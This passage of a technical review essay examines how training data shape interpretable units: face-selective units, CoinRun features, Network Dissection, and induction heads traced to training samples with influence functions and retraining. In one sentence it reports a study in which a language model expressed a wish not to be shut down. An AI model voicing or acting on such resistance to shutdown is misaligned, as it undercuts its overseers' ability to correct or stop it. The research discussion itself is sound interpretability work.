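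The researchers also found units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including the gazania, a flower that looks like a daisy. Classes whose pictures produced similar activations tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.585). The team thinks objects with a simple, distinctive layout are more likely to match some random combination of weights. A face, with its dark eyes and mouth on a lighter oval, may be one such object. Heap and colleagues found a comparable result in random language models, which had latents that seemed meaningful before any training.

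### Faces with and without a label

Baek and colleagues also trained networks on three datasets: 500 ImageNet classes without recognisable faces, the original ImageNet, and ImageNet with an added class of faces. They measured selectivity with

FSI = (R_face − R_other) / √((σ²_face + σ²_other)/2)

where R is a unit's average response to faces or to other objects, and σ² is the variance of those responses.

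Compared with untrained networks, the face units became less selective after training on the images without faces and more selective after training with the added face class. Their preferred images showed a clear face in networks trained on images with faces, but a broken-up face in networks trained without them. This is good evidence that training data can strengthen or weaken selectivity that already exists by chance.

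Training on the original ImageNet also made the face units less selective than in untrained networks, which is harder to explain because ImageNet contains many faces. Exposure to faces may not be enough if separating them from other things doesn't help the network with its training task. Adding a face class made that separation useful, but it also added new photographs, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of the label from that of the photographs. The new photographs came from the study's own image set and may have resembled the test images more than ImageNet's faces did.

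This result also seems at odds with that of Xu and colleagues, whose normal network had seen unlabelled faces and had the more selective channels. The studies define units and measure selectivity differently, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but it is unclear whether unlabelled faces make face units more selective.

The upside-down faces suggest another reason for caution. Baek and colleagues' untrained units responded more to upright faces than to upside-down ones, although their networks had never seen a face either. If the deprived AlexNet's channels lacked this preference, the absence of faces from its training can't be the only reason. Training on objects may have removed the preference, or Xu and colleagues may have missed it, since they tested only two channels on 20 faces.

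### CoinRun with more and fewer levels

Training data can also vary in diversity. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, studied this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. A program generates the levels at random, so researchers can choose how many the agent trains on. The agent is a neural network that learns by trial and error. It takes in a small image of the game and outputs an action and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of reaching the coin.

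Ordinary feature visualisation failed beyond the first layer of this network, producing only clouds of colour whatever regulariser or objective the team tried. They suspect that the agent recognises objects from small patterns of pixels, a method that works well on the game's images but gives unpredictable results on the much wider range of images that an optimiser can reach.

They therefore used images from the game itself. They took a few thousand frames of the agent playing and recorded the activation of every channel at every position in a table A, with a row for each position and a column for each channel. They then approximated it as

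A ≈ WH

where all the numbers in W and H are zero or positive. Each row of H is a feature, made up of one or more channels, and W gives the strength of each feature at each position. To show what a feature responds to, they displayed the patches of the frames where it was strongest.

In the main version of the method, they replaced the activations with estimates of how much each one contributed to the value. If F calculates the value from a layer's activations a, the contributions are

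a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

where ⊙ means multiplying the entries one by one. This tends to pick out features that matter to the agent's predictions. The patches for an agent trained on many levels showed coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

Hilton and colleagues checked the buzzsaw feature by editing the weights so that later layers could not use it. The share of levels that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. The patches had therefore correctly shown a feature that the agent used. However, when the team made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent failed 32% of levels by hitting one, so it must also have had other ways to detect them.

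The team found interpretable features in only one layer, and only after training on many levels. That layer dealt with objects, whose arrangement the game randomises. This led the team to the *diversity hypothesis*, which holds that interpretable features tend to form at a given level of abstraction if and only if the training data are diverse enough at that level. An agent trained on 100 levels can memorise them, but with 100,000 levels it does better to learn to recognise objects such as buzzsaws.

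To test this, they trained agents on seven different numbers of game levels, with two agents for each number. Two researchers rated eight features of each agent on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value made sense.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable (average) | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
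| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

The overall rise is large and appears in both agents and for both raters. It is better evidence about training than any of the patches, because the game, the reward and the kind of network stayed the same. But there is no rise between 100 and 1,000 levels, even though the agents got better at new levels. This does not clearly contradict the hypothesis, which does not say how much diversity is enough, but that omission makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

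Rating by eye also adds a lot of noise. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the first researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the second 8.75%. The researchers did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because an agent that has memorised its levels can predict how many steps remain, which makes the graph of its value estimates unusually smooth. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could exaggerate it. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

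Another possible problem is that the patches come from frames of each agent's own play. If agents trained on few levels produced a narrower set of frames, their features could look different partly because of the probe data, as happened with BERT's neurons. Showing every agent the same frames would rule this out.

The team also made the game's appearance more varied by randomly generating the pictures of the objects, then retrained the agent. Feature visualisation still produced clouds of colour. The team suggests that diversity may matter only if the task requires the agent to deal with it, and that simple visual shortcuts were enough to solve even the altered game.

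Hilton and colleagues released all the agents, so other researchers could rate them again without training new ones. They might not need human raters. The game's program must store the position of each coin and buzzsaw to draw it, so a computer could measure how well a feature's activity overlaps with each kind of object.

### Comparing ImageNet with Places

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had already developed a measure of this kind for photographs. They assembled a probe dataset called Broden, in which people had outlined or labelled 1,197 visual concepts, such as lamps, legs, wood and the colour red. For each unit, they marked the regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions M with the labelled regions L for every concept:

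IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04, which is a low threshold. For example, if a unit's region covers 50 pixels and a lamp covers 100, an overlap of 10 pixels gives a score of 10/140, or about 0.07. People who checked the labels for the last convolutional layer of one AlexNet accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of labels written by humans.

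Bau and colleagues applied this to four kinds of network trained on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. Networks trained on Places had detectors for more distinct concepts than those trained on ImageNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the study, added a fifth kind of network and found the same difference.

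The first study suggests that recognising a scene encourages a network to learn about the several objects in it. For example, a network may need to detect beds and lamps to identify bedrooms. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in the content of their photographs, the number of photographs and the labels, and any of these differences could explain the extra detectors. ImageNet has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, mostly of objects, while the two versions of Places have 1.6 million in 365 classes and 2.4 million in 205.

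The probe data may also favour Places, since many of Broden's labels come from ADE, a collection of annotated scenes. A network trained on ImageNet may have units for particular dog breeds, but those units would get no credit for telling breeds apart if Broden labelled every breed as "dog". The paper acknowledges the general problem that a unit scores badly if Broden has no label for what it detects.

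In another of their comparisons, a network that learned to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors. The network had no colour in its input to respond to, and its task was also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding data. It provides little evidence about withholding a category such as faces, whose parts and shapes also occur elsewhere.

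The number of detectors can also fall without any change to the data. Bau and colleagues rotated the activations of one layer, replacing each unit with a mixture of all the layer's units, and adjusted the next layer so that the network computed the same outputs. This left 80% fewer unique detectors. Adding batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, also greatly reduced the number, although accuracy rose slightly. So if a detector disappears after retraining on different data, the network may still have the information, spread across several units.

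### Matching everything except the data

These experiments control for different things:

| Study | Amount of data | Labels or reward | Networks trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 1.28 or 0.66 million images | 1,000 or 736 classes | 1 normal, 6 without faces |
| Baek and colleagues | All of ImageNet, half its classes, or all of it plus faces | 1,000, 500 or 1,001 classes | 10 of each kind |
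| Hilton and colleagues | 100 to 100,000 levels | Same reward | 2 for each number of levels |
| Bau and colleagues | 1.2, 1.6 or 2.4 million images | Objects or scenes | 4 runs of one Places network |

The random seed affects the number of face units even before training. Baek and colleagues' untrained networks had an average of 250, with a standard deviation of 63. Training several pairs of normal and deprived networks, with the same starting weights within each pair, would reduce this noise. Bau and colleagues' repeated runs produced similar numbers of detectors, which suggests that the total is fairly stable, but a particular detector, such as one for bicycle wheels, may not appear every time.

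The amount of data and the number of classes are easy to match. For each of the 736 classes that Xu and colleagues kept, one could randomly sample the original class for the same number of images as remained after the removal of faces. A network trained on these samples would have the same labels and the same number of images per class, but its training data would still include faces. To test the role of labels separately, one could give a set of face photographs their own label in one dataset and spread the same photographs among existing classes in another.

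Removing every photograph with a face also removes the shoulders, hats and hands in those photographs. Training on the blurred version of ImageNet would avoid this, because only the faces are obscured. The resulting network could be compared with one trained on the unblurred images, with the same classes and the same number of photographs. But a blurred face is still an oval above shoulders, and the network might learn to detect that. Neither removing nor blurring faces would show which individual photographs influenced what the network learned.

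## Induction heads: tracing a component to training examples and retraining to check

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tried to identify the individual training examples that shaped a unit. They studied induction heads, a part of language models. They estimated how much each training example had contributed to these heads, then retrained the models with the highest-ranked examples removed or repeated.

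### How an induction head copies text

An attention head is a part of a language model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. At each position, it divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens so far and takes more information from tokens with more weight. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains A B and later A again, the head raises the probability the model gives to B as the next token.

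Suppose a tokeniser splits the name "Dursley" into " D" and "ursley". The copying then takes three steps:

1. When the name first appears, another head in an earlier layer, called a previous-token head, adds information at "ursley" that the token before it was " D". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this information as occupying its own part of the activation space, where a later head can find it.
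2. When " D" appears again, the induction head compares it with the information stored at each earlier position. The match is at "ursley", so that position gets most of the weight.
3. The head's output raises the score of "ursley" as the next token.

This description fits real heads fairly well, though it leaves out some of what induction heads do. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a replication by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, who replaced heads in small models with simple rules. A rule that always attends to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss difference for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule based on exact A B … A matches recovered about 65%, and extending the rule to match pairs of tokens as well added another 10%.

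Researchers measure induction with random tokens r₁ … r_s, repeated once. If α(i, j) is the attention that position i gives to position j, the score is

average over i of α(s + i, i + 1)

A head's induction score is its attention from each token in the second copy of a repeated sequence to the token that followed it in the first copy. A perfect induction head scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top scores of 0.869 to 0.978 in eight small open models, while a random head would score about 0.011.

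This makes an induction head unusually easy to test. Nobody has to judge whether ten sentences share a theme, and because the tokens are random, the result doesn't depend on the choice of corpus, unlike the results for BERT's neurons. The same score also works in a retrained model, even if a different head performs induction there.

### The influence function, term by term

Influence functions come from robust statistics. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to Hampel's 1974 work. Cook and Weisberg used them in 1980 to find data points with a large effect on a regression, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

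Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss on N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε:

θ̂(ε) = arg min over θ of [ (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ) ]

Setting ε to −1/N would remove z altogether. The influence of z on some measured quantity f is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from zero:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

- ∇L(z, θ̂) is the direction in which the weights would have to move to raise the loss on z fastest. Training moves them the other way, hence the minus sign.
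- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by its inverse makes the movement small in directions where the rest of the data would strongly resist it.
- ∇f(θ̂) describes how much f changes with each weight.

The formula follows from the gradient being zero at a minimum. Giving z extra weight ε adds ε∇L(z) to the gradient, and moving the model's weights by a small amount Δ adds about HΔ. The two have to cancel, so Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z). Multiplying this by ∇f gives the change in f.

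In a model with a single weight, every term is an ordinary number. Suppose H is 4, the gradient of the loss on z is −2, and f rises by 3 for each unit increase in the model's weight. The influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5, so increasing z's weight in the training loss by 0.01 would raise f by about 0.015. If the curve were ten times flatter, with H at 0.4, the same example would have ten times the influence.

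The Hessian is hard to work with because it has about 200 trillion entries for a model with 14 million weights. The EK-FAC method approximates it layer by layer from two much smaller tables, one of how the layer's inputs vary together and one of how the gradients at its outputs vary together. EK-FAC then re-estimates the curvature along each of the directions derived from these tables.

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) uses this approximation to estimate influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model with 810 million parameters produced a response expressing a wish not to be shut down, the most influential texts shared phrases with it, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, the most influential texts were about survival and humanlike emotions in AI. In that work, f measured the model's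 output, such as the probability of a response. The post suggested that influence functions might also help explain particular neurons and circuits.

### Replacing the model's output with one head

Chen and colleagues do this with two changes to the formula. They replace the usual f, the loss on a test example, with a measure of the chosen unit, and they keep only the weights that belong to the unit:

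I(z) = −∇_sub L(z)ᵀ H_sub⁻¹ ∇_sub f

Here "sub" means that the gradients and the Hessian cover only those weights. Kowal and colleagues made a related substitution when they measured influence on a concept direction during fine-tuning.

For an induction head, f is how much the head's own output raises the score of the correct token to copy, summed over positions in random repeated sequences. A head has four tables of weights, of which the query and key tables determine where it attends, and the value and output tables determine what it passes on. The method calculates one influence for the query and key tables together, one for the value table and one for the output table, then adds all three. For a previous-token head, f is the attention to the preceding token, and the calculation uses only the query and key tables.

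Scoring the entire training corpus would have taken too much computation, so the team scored only samples from the period when each head formed. They trained the four smallest models in the Pythia family, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters, using the published settings but saving checkpoints more often. For the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from training steps 1,000 to 1,999. This took 11.6 GPU hours, compared with 47.3 for the 160-million-parameter model.

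### Retraining with samples removed or repeated

Chen and colleagues removed samples by blocking their gradients, so the model processed them without learning from them. They repeated samples by inserting extra copies at a chosen step. They say these changes affected at most 10% of the samples in the scored period, but the settings they list for the largest model slightly exceed that, with 100,000 of 819,200 samples repeated, or about 12%. They kept the seed and the order of the data the same.

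Removing the top-ranked samples delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or inserting the same number of random samples had little effect. The results were similar for previous-token heads.

Random samples are a weak control if the method has merely found repetitive text. The team therefore also inserted text with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens as the top-ranked samples, and with similar subject matter and entropy (a measure of unpredictability). The top-ranked samples still had the largest effect. The retrained models ranked in the same order whether the researchers measured the head's attention pattern or how much the correct token's score fell when they switched off the head.

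This is the most direct evidence so far that identified training samples affect a particular unit. The comparison across seeds is less complete. It showed that the top-ranked samples overlapped heavily, but it did not measure how much the heads varied between retrained models.

The effect extended beyond the head that the team had used for the ranking. In the smallest model, the samples chosen for one induction head had scores about ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads, and removing or repeating them changed the other induction heads too. In the largest model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads became stronger. If another head can take over induction, measuring one head would overstate how much the model lost. It may be more accurate to say that the samples affect induction than that they affect a particular head.

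### Colour settings, topology and nonsense

Many of the top-ranked samples are not what most people would call language. One is an XML settings file that gives each colour a long, nearly identical block of letters. Others include a short piece of PHP code, a LaTeX discussion of topological spaces, two almost identical database entries for a law degree in Romania, and the letters "Aczg" repeated many times.

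Such texts give a model many chances to lower its loss by copying. Chen and colleagues also found that, among samples with a positive effect, the top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Anthropic had found a similarly uneven spread of influence on model outputs.

To test whether the structure of these texts was what mattered, Chen and colleagues generated artificial texts. They gave the 2,000 top-ranked samples for the smallest model to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which described about 900 distinct templates and wrote programs to produce new text from each. The researchers added between 10,000 and 100,000 artificial samples to the training data of each Pythia model.

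| Model | Induction score without the artificial text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31M | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70M | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160M | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The scores rose by 10% to 16%, which is only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the table gives no error bars. The scores come from the end of the period in which the heads form, so they measure how far the heads had developed by then. The finished 70M and 160M models in *Reading Without a Reader* scored 0.869 and 0.978, although that paper's measure may differ slightly.

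The consistent rise supports the idea that repetitive structure matters more than topic. However, templates drawn from real samples also preserve other features, such as typical lengths and punctuation. Variety seems to matter too. In the smallest model, 50,000 or fewer artificial samples worked better than the same number of real top-ranked ones, but at 100,000, the real samples worked better. The researchers suggest that the limited set of templates had run out of new patterns.

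Templates from the 160M model raised that model's score only to 0.521, less than templates from the smallest model did. The reason is unclear. If this finding holds up, researchers could use a small model to find helpful text for training a larger one.

### Influential text and activating text

Induction heads by definition activate on text with repeated sequences, and the most influential training samples look much like that text. Someone who had looked only at activating examples might therefore have guessed, roughly correctly, that repetitive text produced the head. This case supports the usual way of interpreting activating examples better than the arms on the dumbbells do.

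But Chen and colleagues did not measure how far the most influential samples overlap with the most activating ones. They compared influential samples across heads and across seeds instead. Two of their checks suggest that the overlap would be incomplete. Text with matching repetitions had less effect than the top-ranked samples, even though repetition activates the head. A version of the method that measured only where the head attends, and not what it copies, also found less effective samples than the full method.

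Text that activates an induction head may do little to train it. A phrase such as "United States" may activate the head whenever it recurs, but a model that has learned how often "States" follows "United" can predict "States" without copying, so the example does little to improve the head. An example's influence also depends on the state of the model at that point in training. Once the model can continue "AczgAczg" almost perfectly, more of the same string still activates the head but produces hardly any gradient.

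Measuring the overlap would be easy for the smallest model. A researcher could rank the same 1,024,000 samples by how strongly they activate the head and compare the top 100,000 with the 100,000 most influential. Two unrelated lists of that size would share about 9,800 samples by chance. Retraining without the most activating samples would show whether a simple search for activating examples can find text that shaped the head.

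### Data that speed up a head and data it needs

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, removing the top-ranked samples from training or adding extra copies of them mainly changed how quickly the induction heads formed. Models trained either way eventually reached similar induction scores, so calling the samples necessary for the head's development, as Chen and colleagues do, is too strong.

To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose a head forms once the model has accumulated 10,000 units of training signal in favour of it. In each step, the top-ranked tenth of the samples contributes 5 units and the rest contribute 5 in total.

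| Training data | Signal per step | Steps until the head forms |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 10 | 1,000 |
| Top-ranked tenth removed | 5 | 2,000 |
| Random tenth removed | 9 | 1,111 |
| Top-ranked tenth repeated once | 15 | 667 |

Whether a model has an induction head at step 1,500 depends on the top-ranked samples, but at step 2,500 every model has one and the data effect is zero. An estimate of the data effect therefore means little without the training step at which it was measured.

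The experiments are consistent with this. The influential samples were spread evenly over the period studied, with no cluster just before the scores suddenly rose. The team also replaced the influential samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential samples from earlier or later steps. Both kinds of replacement worked far better than random ones.

Induction scores rose noticeably even when the researchers blocked the gradients of a random 95% of the samples, so no particular file of colour settings can be essential. But the remaining 5% still contains the usual share of repetitive text, so the result doesn't show that a model could develop an induction head without repetition.

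*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing that. The researchers trained billion-parameter models on the same text collection, but ignored the loss on every token that completed a pair of tokens already seen in the context. If "Dursley" appeared twice, for example, the second "ursley" would not count. This removed 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens from the loss, although they remained in the models' input.

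After 5,000 steps, the altered model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A model that ignored the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%, so nearly all of the drop was due to which tokens were ignored. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had an induction score above 0.8 at some point in training. In the altered model, only one did, and that head developed gradually.

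This is a much larger effect than delaying a head, and it lasted until training ended at step 19,900. But besides removing the reward for copying, the experiment gave the model a reason to learn not to copy, because repeating what followed the previous occurrence was always wrong among the tokens that still counted. Six of the ten heads with the highest scores in the altered model lowered the score of the correct token. A more neutral test would also ignore the tokens for which copying gives the wrong answer.

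Some of the remaining tendency may come from the random starting weights. Şahin and colleagues fed activations from a partly trained model, which already had previous-token heads, into untrained later layers. The highest induction score in those layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122. That is still very low, but some of the heads that responded later became strong induction heads. As with the face units in untrained networks, training may strengthen a preference that a unit already has by chance.

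Şahin and colleagues also describe work by Wang and Murfet, who could speed up, delay or prevent the formation of induction heads in a 3-million-parameter model by changing how much individual tokens counted in training. Repetitive predictions as a category therefore seem close to necessary for induction heads to form, though almost any particular sample can be replaced.

The same experiment also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' conclusion that induction heads drive in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Their evidence is that removing or repeating the influential samples changed how much the model's predictions improved between the start of a text and its 500th token. Şahin and colleagues found that a measure of this kind mostly reflects copying. They tested tasks such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals,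 and made sure that the answer was not in the prompt. The model with little ability to copy got 22.1% right, and the ordinary model got 15.1%. Repetitive samples may well improve copying, but induction heads need not be the basis of every kind of learning from a prompt.

### How reliable the rankings are

Influence functions have a poor record in large networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested them on datasets ranging from a small set of flower measurements to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the architecture, the weight decay and the choice of test example.

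Part of the problem comes from ∇f, the only term in the formula that depends on the test example. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) shows for a simple network that this term becomes more sensitive to tiny changes in the input as the number of inputs to the network grows. Chen and colleagues average over many random sequences, which probably makes their ranking more stable than one based on a single test sentence.

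An estimate that doesn't match a retrained model may still be correct, because the retrained model also varies by chance. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, note that the reason for influence functions' fragility remains unclear. They first checked the method where its mathematical assumptions hold, then examined the procedures researchers use to validate it.

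Those assumptions do not hold for an induction head that is still forming. The derivation assumes that the weights minimise the average loss, but Chen and colleagues apply the formula during a rapid change, when the weights are still far from a minimum. The scores are therefore better used to choose samples for retraining than to measure what each sample did.

The retraining tests show that the ranking is good enough to pick useful groups of around 100,000 samples, but not that it orders the samples within those groups correctly. Nobody trained a model with only the colour settings file removed, and the effect would probably be too small to detect.

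The ranking also leaves out indirect effects. An induction head needs information from a previous-token head, so a sample that improves the previous-token head also helps the induction head. The formula misses this because it covers only the induction head's own weights. Chen and colleagues considered adding up the influence along the whole path but thought it would bring in too much noise. Retraining the whole model with or without the chosen samples does include their indirect effects, but it can't reveal samples that the ranking missed.

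There is even less evidence for larger models and for components other than attention heads. Chen and colleagues ranked training samples for two OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain the models. The top samples include alphabetical word lists, tables of months and repeated phrases with small variations. The team suggests that larger models respond to a more abstract kind of repetition. That would fit Anthropic's results, but the OLMo models were also trained on different text from the Pythia models, which could explain the difference.

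They also ranked samples for two SAE latents in the 70M Pythia model. The top samples were full of LaTeX formulas for one latent and line breaks for the other, as one might expect from the latents' activating examples. Without retraining, these results are little evidence of whether the method would have found anything different for a latent such as OpenAI's "toxic persona".

### Susceptibilities

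Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, propose a measure that covers changes to the overall mix of data as well as changes to single examples. Let q be the ordinary training text and q′ another kind, such as computer code. The altered mix is

q_h = (1 − h)q + h q′

For a component C, such as an attention head, let φ be how much the ordinary loss rises when C's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed. The *susceptibility* of C to the new text is proportional to the rate at which the average of φ changes as h rises from zero. This average is taken over many settings of the weights, and settings with a low loss get more probability.

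This sounds as if it would require a new model for each mix, but the rate equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

where ΔL is the loss on q′ minus the loss on q, and Cov measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. Baker and colleagues can therefore leave the data alone. They make many small random changes to the trained weights, in a way that favours low loss, and record both quantities each time.

Susceptibility can also be calculated for a single token. If the changes to a head that raise the ordinary loss also tend to raise the loss on that token, the susceptibility is negative, and they interpret the head as helping to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction. One form of influence function is a special case in which the change to the data is one added example and φ is the loss on a test example.

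The team tested this on a model with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They calculated the susceptibility of every head to 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets, then looked for the main patterns of variation. One pattern separated the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads, and matched tokens that complete a repeated pair. It appeared in four independently trained models. But it accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, because the heads mostly respond to tokens in similar ways.

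Computing susceptibilities doesn't require inverting the Hessian, but the results depend on how well the random changes explore the nearby weights, which Baker and colleagues call their method's main limitation. The method also starts from an already trained model, so a head's current sensitivity to repeated text does not prove that repeated text created it. The study did not retrain a model on a different mix of data to check.

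### Following features through training

Another approach is to track features as they form during training. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) use a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns from the activations of several checkpoints at once. It produces one list of features for all the checkpoints, so the researchers don't have to match separate lists. They found that most features begin to form around a particular point in training, and more complex ones form later. They describe an early phase in which the model learns the statistics of the text and a later phase in which it learns features.

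*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies the idea to a Pythia model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Early features tended to respond to particular tokens, while later ones covered grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. Some of the later features kept developing after the model's accuracy had stopped rising.

As with the persona directions, comparing checkpoints doesn't identify the text responsible for a feature. Chen and colleagues found that the samples that influenced induction heads were spread evenly through the period they studied, so it would be a mistake to look for the cause only in the text the model trained on just before the heads appeared. Text from the steps in which the scores shot up was no more influential than text from the hundreds of steps before.
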